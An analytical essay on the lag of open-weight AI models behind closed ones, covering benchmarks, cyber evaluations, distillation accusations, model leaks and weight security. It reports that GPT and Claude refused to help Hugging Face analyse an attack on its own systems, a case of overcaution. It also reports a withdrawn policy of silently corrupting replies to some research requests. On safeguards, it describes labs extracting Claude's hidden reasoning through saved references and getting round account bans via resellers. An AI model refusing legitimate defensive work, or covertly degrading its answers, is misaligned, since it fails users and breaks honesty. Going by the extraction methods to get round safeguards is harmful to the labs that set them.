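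Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and train a model on similar tasks, which is harder with a private one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Similarly, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

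A larger comparison, covering 17 benchmarks, supports the same conclusion. Researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. This gave about 110 measurements. In the spring of 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

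Factors other than tuning for public tests may also explain open models' weaker results on private ones. Testers often run an open model on another company's servers to keep private questions from its developer, and those servers may run it badly and lower its score. CAISI avoided this problem by using its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Closed labs may also have had an unfair advantage on some private tests. OpenAI, for instance, had access to material from the private mathematics test FrontierMath.

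The threshold method also leaves out thresholds that no open model has passed yet, so it can measure how long past gaps lasted but not how long current ones will last. Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, so the researchers relied mostly on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which measurements to keep, and overruled it in some cases.

Open models can also be far behind on less familiar tasks. Epoch AI wrote a test in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

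### Cyber capabilities

Governments measure how far open models lag behind in hacking ability so that defenders know how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. One network had about 20 computers and required a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

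AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned their setup. It also considered the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them. A model that gets stuck halfway through a network may lack hacking skill or may struggle to follow a long plan.

Other cyber estimates are close to AISI's. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, used 291 tasks to measure how long a task, in human working time, each model could handle. It found that open models lagged by 5.7 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built only from cyber benchmarks. On that index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier.

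AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean that open models fell further behind between July and October. But there is a reason to expect a longer lag in the autumn. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its result didn't indicate how soon open models would make the same jump. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

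By September, Anthropic's researchers thought open models had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. They showed that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, which is a looser standard than matching Mythos Preview's scores. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in emphasising the dangers of a rival's open release.

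General impressions of a model can differ widely from its test results in one field, as they did for Kimi K3. When it appeared in July 2026, voters on the Arena website ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. But a joint test by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

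### SemiAnalysis's three eras

In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers design each test for the models of its time and stop caring about it once models do well. They divided the history into three eras and used school mathematics and short programs for the first, harder reasoning problems for the second, and long tasks at a computer for the third. They set the best result in each era to 100 and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

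| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time to match | Average time between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

(The 17 months run from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.)

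Each catch-up took about half as long as the one before. This is the best evidence that the lag is steadily shrinking, but it rests on three measurements, and the last depends on a debatable choice of starting model. SemiAnalysis began the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open models took six months to match it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the last drop in catch-up time is from 8.5 months to 6, or about 29%.

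An open model that matches an era's first closed model can still trail the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after opening GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, so when Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, that model had not been OpenAI's best for 16 months. Closed labs also released models much more often in the later eras. Dividing each era's catch-up time by the average interval between closed releases gives a lag of 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third, so open models have not gained ground on that measure.

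In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag on both private and public benchmarks was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since, which also conflicts with a steady halving. R1's lag is disputed. Some comparisons treat R1 as equal to o1-preview, which gives a lag of 130 days, but SemiAnalysis scored it 12.1 points lower and did not count the gap as closed until DeepSeek's May update.

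Cloutier and colleagues also warned that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to everyday work, as their preference for Fable 5 over Kimi K3 had shown. High scores don't guarantee good work from closed models either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Models that labs have but don't release

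All these estimates count from the day a closed model is released or announced, but the lab has had it for longer. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Safety testing accounts for some of this time.

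Correcting for the delay between training and release can make a large difference. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5 came out, but 289 days, or nine and a half months, after the assumed end of Fable 5's training. The longer figure overstates the lag between the two companies' research because Amazon also needed time between finishing Ergo and publishing it, though a company that publishes weights can skip much of the work of running a safe public service.

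Some people suspect that longer safety testing has made the latest lags look shorter than they are. Cloutier and colleagues replied that such delays are not new, since GPT-4's was longer than Fable 5's. The reply is only partly convincing, because their comparison doesn't measure a lag from either of those models. To correct the trend, they would need to know when OpenAI finished GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-preview and when Anthropic finished Opus 4.5.

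Labs also keep some models private altogether, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results. The published lags therefore probably understate how far open models trail in research, though this doesn't matter to someone choosing a product.

### Reaching a home computer

The best open-weight models need a server, so people who want to run a model at home wait longer for the same performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. It has not listed an update since.

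The ECI data from May 2026 allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, scores 144.88. Closed labs had passed that level on 16 April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.27, so the lag was a little over ten months. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of this size takes up just under 20 GB, which fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

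This supports the earlier finding, but only with one model. Epoch AI scored the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, rather than one compressed for a home computer.

### After Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open models with the new frontier on 3 December, using an Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time. Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

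Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka's figures for earlier releases, also measured on the day the weights appeared, follow no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, so counting from that day would shorten the model's lag by 12 days.

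The performance gap changed much more than the lag did. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, so some of the increase in the gap may come from a new version. Even so, anyone measuring the gap would have concluded in October, but not in December, that open models had almost caught up.

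A very difficult new benchmark also shows a wide gap. SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields where it thinks the best models are worth most, such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Google's two best models, also closed, came fifth and sixth with 10.9% and 10.1%. The Chinese open-weight models ranked below them, so they scored no more than about half as much as the leader. The true difference may be larger, because safety filters stopped the leading models from attempting some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

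### Looking for the leak in the data

None of these series shows a change that could be attributed to the LLaMA leak, and most start too late to show one. Raschka's begins in May 2024, and AISI's published comparisons go back only to 2025. Epoch AI's October 2025 average starts in January 2023, two months before the leak, so it includes almost no earlier data for comparison. yaroslavvb's series includes models from 2023 but scores them on an index built around the hard tests of 2026, which does not reliably rank such weak models.

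The available scores for 2023 start with a jump, from GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven days after the LLaMA files appeared on 4chan. Falcon-40B was 22 ECI points behind it in May, Llama 2 70B was 13 behind in July, and Yi-34B was 9 behind in November. Open models were gaining quickly, but each of these three came from a well-funded organisation that had trained a new base model, not from volunteers who had improved the leaked one. The leak may have encouraged some of those organisations to release their weights, but the scores can't show whether it did.

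The leak's one immediate effect on the lag was to make LLaMA-65B the best open-weight model that anyone could download.

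## What lets followers catch up and what holds them back

The best-known open models of spring 2023 were copies of LLaMA that students and volunteers had cheaply improved. The leading ones of 2026 come from companies that train their own base models, most of them Chinese. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast episode with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Nathan Lambert put Moonshot and Z.ai in the top tier of open-model developers, with DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind. He guessed that an American company would join this group by late November. Amazon came closest, but its Ergo still trailed Moonshot's best model in December.

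These companies have investors and large research teams, but they have far less compute than the closed labs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax combined. In an essay for Epoch AI in April 2026, Anson Ho asked how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or train on their models' output. In each case, the follower closes the gap only if it gains more than the leaders do.

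### Inventing and copying

Of the three routes, Ho thinks only invention could put a follower ahead. The other two mainly help it catch up, though a lab that has caught up needs a smaller invention to take the lead. A shortage of compute also gives followers a reason to gamble on unusual ideas, because they lose less when a training run fails. DeepSeek invented a way to shrink the KV cache and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. More recently, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said in an interview (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*) that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, let Kimi K3 learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would otherwise have learned from 40 trillion. Moonshot also says its new architecture made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

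Ho nevertheless expects the leaders to invent faster. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas and check whether they still work at large scale. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

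Copying can be quick. Academics got fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Their version scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for the original. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Knowing that something is possible helps, because a lab can put all its effort into an approach it knows will work.

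However, Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new closed model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time. Z.ai and MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they have to work a lot out for themselves. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those with open models.

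Lambert is less sure that compute matters so much. He had expected the gap between open and closed models to grow as training became more expensive, but said in July that it seemed to be shrinking. He suspects that Chinese labs get more out of each dollar, perhaps because staff and equipment cost less in China. A Moonshot engineer offered him another explanation, that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. If so, Moonshot would lose that cost advantage once it caught up.

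### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Ho finds distillation the most promising way for followers to catch up, because it helps a weak lab more than a strong one. His best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
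| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion weights, although the two use similar amounts of computation per token. It came close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of it on the harder AIME problems, and on GPQA it scored only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much the small models had learned.

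Ho also cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold saving. He concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

DeepSeek's own paper describes using ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 written examples to train smaller models from R1. A rival could do the same with text from a closed model if it could get the reasoning as well as the answers. Ho instead says the smaller models learned from the probabilities R1 gives to every possible next token. Companies don't offer these to customers, but a rival using the method in DeepSeek's paper wouldn't need them.

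The lag formula used earlier gives a rough idea of what a several-fold saving is worth. Suppose that leaders and followers both increase their spending 3.6-fold a year while algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. A follower's effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute is one year behind. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a quarter, its handicap is only 2.5-fold, and the lag is

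log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 0.4 years,

or just under five months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by half, the lag is a little over eight months. Many of the measured lags are in this region. With such rough inputs the agreement may be luck, but it does suggest how labs with so little compute could be only months behind.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

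Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a marking scheme. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from IP addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

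None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made a later accusation, alleging that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. This time a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, responded, joking that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable "went public on July 1". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

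Xian's timing argument doesn't rule out distillation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. That is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but a lab could add distilled examples near the end of training. Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its architecture. Even Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI who attacked K3 as harmful to investment in leading models, accepted that distillation couldn't explain its performance. On 30 September, OpenAI still accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Ball and OpenAI could both be right, because a lab can distil on a large scale and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

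By then Anthropic had made much larger claims. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. The table shows the five for which it gives counts, with daily averages calculated from those counts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
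| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that SenseTime, the sixth lab, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records itself.

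Most of the labs wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides from customers. Claude's answers carry a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that Claude can return to it later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the text of the reasoning.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with some users of coding tools. If true, this could distort measurements of the lag, because a tester who used Moonshot's own service might sometimes have been scoring Claude. CAISI avoids this problem by running published weights on its own servers.

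Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted can't have helped train Qwen 3.5 Flash or the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6, because Alibaba released the first in February and the second by April, before the period the count covers. Alibaba may have collected other exchanges earlier.

The American government supported the accusations. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory that described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a normal practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also objected that the advisory contained no evidence. Beijing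 had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models, Deccan Chronicle reported in July in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. It hasn't published the logs that would let outsiders check its counts of exchanges. But large-scale distillation seems likely, because Anthropic's descriptions are detailed and OpenAI has made similar complaints about distillation of its own models. The claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy has much less support, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a model.

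### How much the copied answers help

Soon after the February accusation, Lambert tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, because Olmo 3, which he had worked on, was trained with about 20 billion tokens of example answers. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but that judgment is now out of date, since Anthropic counted 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, though the labs used some exchanges to clean or grade data rather than as training text.

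Training on more text from a better model doesn't always help. Lambert said researchers have repeatedly tried replacing an old teacher model, QwQ-32B, with much stronger ones, and haven't found that the strongest model makes the best teacher. He wasn't sure he could improve an Olmo model even with Claude's full reasoning. He and Brand also pointed out that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its answers, since no closed lab's defences protect them.

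Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, mainly because labs now do the most important part of a model's later training with reinforcement learning.

### Running a model in order to train it

Running a model and training one are no longer as separate as they were in 2023. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, such as fixing a program, and another program checks whether each attempt worked. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

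score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Labs therefore need a constant supply of problems that their model can solve only some of the time.

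The method adjusts the probabilities of the model's own choices, so the attempts have to come from the model in training, and a lab can't use Claude's instead. Lambert recalled that the American developer Thinking Machines had used perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts in one final run. At 10,000 tokens each, 30 million attempts would come to 300 billion tokens. Generating them would cost about $90,000 at the speed DeepSeek reported for its servers in early 2025 and a price of $2 an hour per chip. Long coding jobs need many more tokens per attempt, and simulated computers to work on, so real runs can cost far more. When the price of tokens falls, a lab can generate more attempts on the same budget.

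Labs can also use cheap inference to produce training text. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 65% for ten attempts and over 99% for fifty. A lab can keep the correct solutions and fine-tune the model on them, so that the next version solves such problems more often. A model can also use more inference to reason for longer before it answers, which improves the result, and that reasoning can become training text too.

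These methods are available to everybody, so a leader with ten times the compute can generate ten times as many attempts. But followers have some advantages. Brand noted that Chinese labs have few users compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their compute for training. If a leader uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, and a follower with a tenth as much compute uses 20%, the leader has only five times as much left for training. Brand also said that Chinese chips are especially useful for generating attempts, which would free a lab's Nvidia chips for the rest of training. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips.

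A follower loses the first advantage when people start using its model. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's release, demand had used nearly all of Moonshot's server capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers so it could serve its existing ones.

Closed models can still help with reinforcement learning by grading attempts. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that this makes distillation more important. Lambert strongly disagreed, because he thought sending millions of attempts to a model like Fable would be far too slow and expensive, and that a lab's own grader might be just as good. Anthropic's September figures weaken the argument about scale. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are several times the number of attempts in the run that Lambert described, and Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude to judge its models' output. Resellers that pay with stolen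 cards also make the official price less of an obstacle. Even so, followers still need their own compute to produce the attempts being graded.

### What could lengthen the lag

The leaders may pull further ahead in compute. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, found that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. American companies are building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy. In the earlier example, a compute gap of thirtyfold instead of tenfold would lengthen the lag from just under five months to more than ten, even with the fourfold saving from distillation. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that it may be "actually widening". But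 Lambert believes that in the months before July 2026 Chinese labs greatly increased their use of smuggled chips, and of restricted chips in other countries.

Closed labs can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. It now shows customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 it began blocking a common trick for extracting the original reasoning. In October it reported that, in early results, distillers got 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. If distillation matters as much as the American agencies believe, followers should fall further behind as they train new models without this data. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November doesn't rule this out, because Moonshot could have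 collected data for it before the new defences.

One lab's defences may only push distillers towards another lab. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model. Lawfare doubts anyone can shut down the grey market in model access, since there is too much money in it. It sees more promise in penalties for particular companies, but notes that these would complicate US-China trade.

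Leading labs can use their best models in their own research before anyone else has them. In April, Ho described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. This benefit could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. Followers also get some help from leaders' models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its training environments and to research model designs. In June, Anthropic said it would silently interfere with some AI research requests, which made up about 0.03% of all traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" on subjects such as chip design, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after other researchers protested. A lab could still refuse such requests openly, or keep its best research model to itself.

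Finally, the companies that publish weights could stop. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed since mid-2024, though it announced in July 2026 that its next large one would be open. Meta has also changed course, and MiniMax has been making its licences more restrictive. Others have become more open, as Baidu did after the success of DeepSeek's R1, and Huang said that Moonshot would continue to publish its models. The open-weight lag therefore depends on a few companies' plans. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing, the lag would start to grow even if their models kept improving as fast as before.

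### If a frontier model leaked today

If somebody leaked the weights of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra online, followers' lag would drop to zero at once and then start to grow again.

A leak from a closed lab today would mainly help organisations, whereas the LLaMA leak mainly helped individuals with laptops. Few people could run the leaked model at home. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose how large their models are, but Kimi K3 gives some idea of the likely size. Its files come to about 1.6 TB, nearly seven times as much as all four LLaMA models together, and Brand said that just loading them takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Even the heavily compressed versions need over 500 GB of memory. Companies and governments could easily run such a model, and so could criminals who rented or broke into a suitable server.

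People who stole a closed model's weights might need some time to get the model working. Before LLaMA leaked, Meta had published its code and a paper describing its design. Developers of open models now give hosting companies the weights in advance and often have support for the serving program vLLM ready days or weeks before release. Thieves would have none of this help unless they also stole the code. The names and sizes of the matrices in the weight files would reveal a good deal about the design, but skilled engineers could take much longer to reconstruct an unusual model than a familiar one.

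A second leak, in January 2024, shows how easily volunteers can run and adapt a leaked model when its design is familiar. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, already quantised in llama.cpp's file format. People with powerful home computers could run it immediately, and its answers were good enough to start rumours that it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal and joked that the uploader might credit Mistral. Volunteers converted the compressed weights back to 16 bits, which couldn't restore the lost precision but let them fine-tune the model and merge it with others.

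The miqu leak did Mistral little visible harm. The company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, about a month later and kept its weights private at first. But miqu was an old model, and other models already had its abilities, so the episode is weak evidence of how much harm leaking the world's best model would do.

The most serious difference today is in what the models can do without safeguards. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Other safeguards, such as request screening and customer identity checks, run on the lab's servers and wouldn't be part of the leak. The protections that made Z.ai give up on Fable's hacking skills would therefore be useless. Defenders would also gain something. Brand described how Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July and had to use GLM, a weaker open model, because GPT and Claude refused to help. But attackers could use a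 leaked model immediately, while most companies couldn't legally use it.

Funded followers would probably gain the most. They could read the model's hidden reasoning, collect its full probability distributions and generate as much training text as their chips allowed, and the original lab couldn't stop them by banning accounts. In March 2023 hardly any outside company could use LLaMA this way, and LLaMA was well behind GPT-4. Like Meta, the original lab couldn't recall the files. It could only reduce their value by releasing a better model, which wouldn't make the leaked one less dangerous.

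### Keeping weights secure

Both the LLaMA and miqu leaks almost certainly began with someone who had received the files legitimately. The think tank RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping all copies on a small number of well-protected systems and giving as few people as possible access to them. Meta and Mistral had instead given complete copies to outsiders. A closed lab that serves its model only from its own machines removes that risk, but people can still steal the weights by breaking in or bribing an employee.

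Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal groups and most insiders, and the fifth the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought labs couldn't yet reach the fifth level and would probably need government help to do so.

The size of modern models makes them somewhat easier to protect. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy Kimi K3's 1.6 TB in about three and a half hours. If the lab limited outgoing data to ten megabits a second, the copy would take two weeks, giving its staff far more time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. Quantisation weakens these limits, because a thief who compressed the weights first would need only about a third of the time to send them.

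A state that stole a frontier model would also have little reason to publish it. It could use the model in secret, which wouldn't change the public lag between open and closed models.

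## What open models did to prices and to closed labs' strategy

A lab that keeps its weights secure still has to persuade customers to pay for its model. The memo that Patel and Ahmad published implies that anything an open-weight model can do should become cheap, and so does the milder view that closed labs will stay ahead but earn less. Those capabilities have become cheap, although open models caused only part of the fall in prices. But the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose fifty-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026.

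### The price of a given score

To measure how fast AI gets cheaper, researchers pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using about three years of prices, up to early 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

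The table lists some of the models that set a new low price for matching GPT-3 or GPT-4 on the MMLU exam, according to Epoch AI's data. The prices are based on three input tokens for every output token.

| Score to match | Date | Model | Weights | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 43.9% | March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 2.00 |
| | July 2023 | Llama 2 13B Chat | Open | 0.56 |
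| | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Open | 0.20 |
| | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.10 |
| | October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | Closed | 0.07 |
| GPT-4's 86% | March 2023 | GPT-4 | Closed | 37.50 |
| | November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 15.00 |
| | May 2024 | GPT-4o | Closed | 7.50 |
| | February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 0.18 |

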